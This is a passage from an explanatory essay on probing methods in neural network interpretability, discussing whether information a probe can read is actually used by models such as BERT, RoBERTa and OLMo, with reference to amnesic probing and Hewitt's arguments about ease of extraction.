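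A network can perform its task worse even when its normalised score is stable. In the four largest of the five network sizes (the smallest learned unreliably), prediction errors were 12 to 15 times larger on the shifted data than on familiar data. These errors were within 3% of those of a predictor given τ² on familiar data, but 2.1 to 2.6 times as large as that predictor's on shifted data. Some of the deterioration was unavoidable, because the shifted data contain less information about τ². The networks may also have made poorer use of information that they still represented. Probes cannot separate these explanations, because they do not measure how the rest of a network uses a vector.

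### Information the network may not use

A broader objection based on the same limitation is that information a probe can read may not affect the network's output. For example, in the layer that encodes the tags of ambiguous words, if every later weight on the coordinate holding those tags is zero, the coordinate has no effect on the output, but the layer's conditional score is still 0.25 bits.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2021), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, found that this concern is realistic, because their models could learn to encode linguistic properties that the task did not need. They studied natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, and used control datasets in which a linguistic property does not help with the task. For example, if every sentence were in the past tense, tense could not help separate right answers from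 wrong ones.

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) instead removed a property from BERT's vectors and measured the effect on its word predictions. If the property matters, those predictions should get worse. To remove it, they trained a linear probe for the property, projected the vectors to eliminate the directions the probe relied on, and repeated these steps with new probes until their accuracy fell to a baseline level. They found no correlation between how well a probe could predict a property and how much removing that property affected BERT.

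That finding concerns ordinary probes, but conditional probes have the same problem, since they also measure only what a new classifier can read. The effect of deleting the directions that predict part of speech is also hard to interpret. Most words have one usual tag, so those directions also help identify the word, and deleting them could harm word prediction even if BERT made no separate use of grammar. A closer counterpart to conditional probing would delete only the tag information that is missing from the embedding.

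More recently, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues studied whether language models plan ahead. They estimated mutual information by training a separate network to compress a model's internal vectors into a small set of codes, then counting how often pairs of codes occurred together. They found that the vectors preserved information about correct continuations that the model did not go on to produce. The amount varied with task difficulty and model quality. This extra information wasn't necessarily unused, because the model may have used it to choose between the alternatives.

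Hewitt replies that ease of extraction is worth knowing in itself. Developers adapt the same pretrained network to many tasks and may never use its original predictions. A later system may read a middle layer directly, or further training may make a neglected property important. For this purpose, Hewitt proposes that "a system knows exactly what it makes easier to predict".

As with his two puzzle boxes, the difference lies in how much work remains. In an example he takes from Scott Aaronson, we seem to know a prime of the form 2^k − 1 because a computer can quickly write out its digits, but we do not seem to know the next prime after it, because nobody has a comparably fast method for that.

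*Probe with Participation Trophies* gives some support to the argument about adapted models. The study compared two saved versions of the language model OLMo, each with 3.5% accuracy on a set of arithmetic problems. After the same training with rewards for correct answers, their best runs reached 8.5% and 55%, a difference that was not visible in their initial outputs. But the study measured how the models responded to further training, not how well a conventional probe scored, so it does not establish that readable information predicts how well a model will adapt.

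Hewitt's reply works for claims about what another system could read from a layer, but not for claims about how a network produces its own output. Hewitt accepts that causal studies are useful for those. To find out whether RoBERTa uses the 0.219 bits in its top layer to fill in masked words, a researcher would have to change that layer's vectors and see how the predictions respond.
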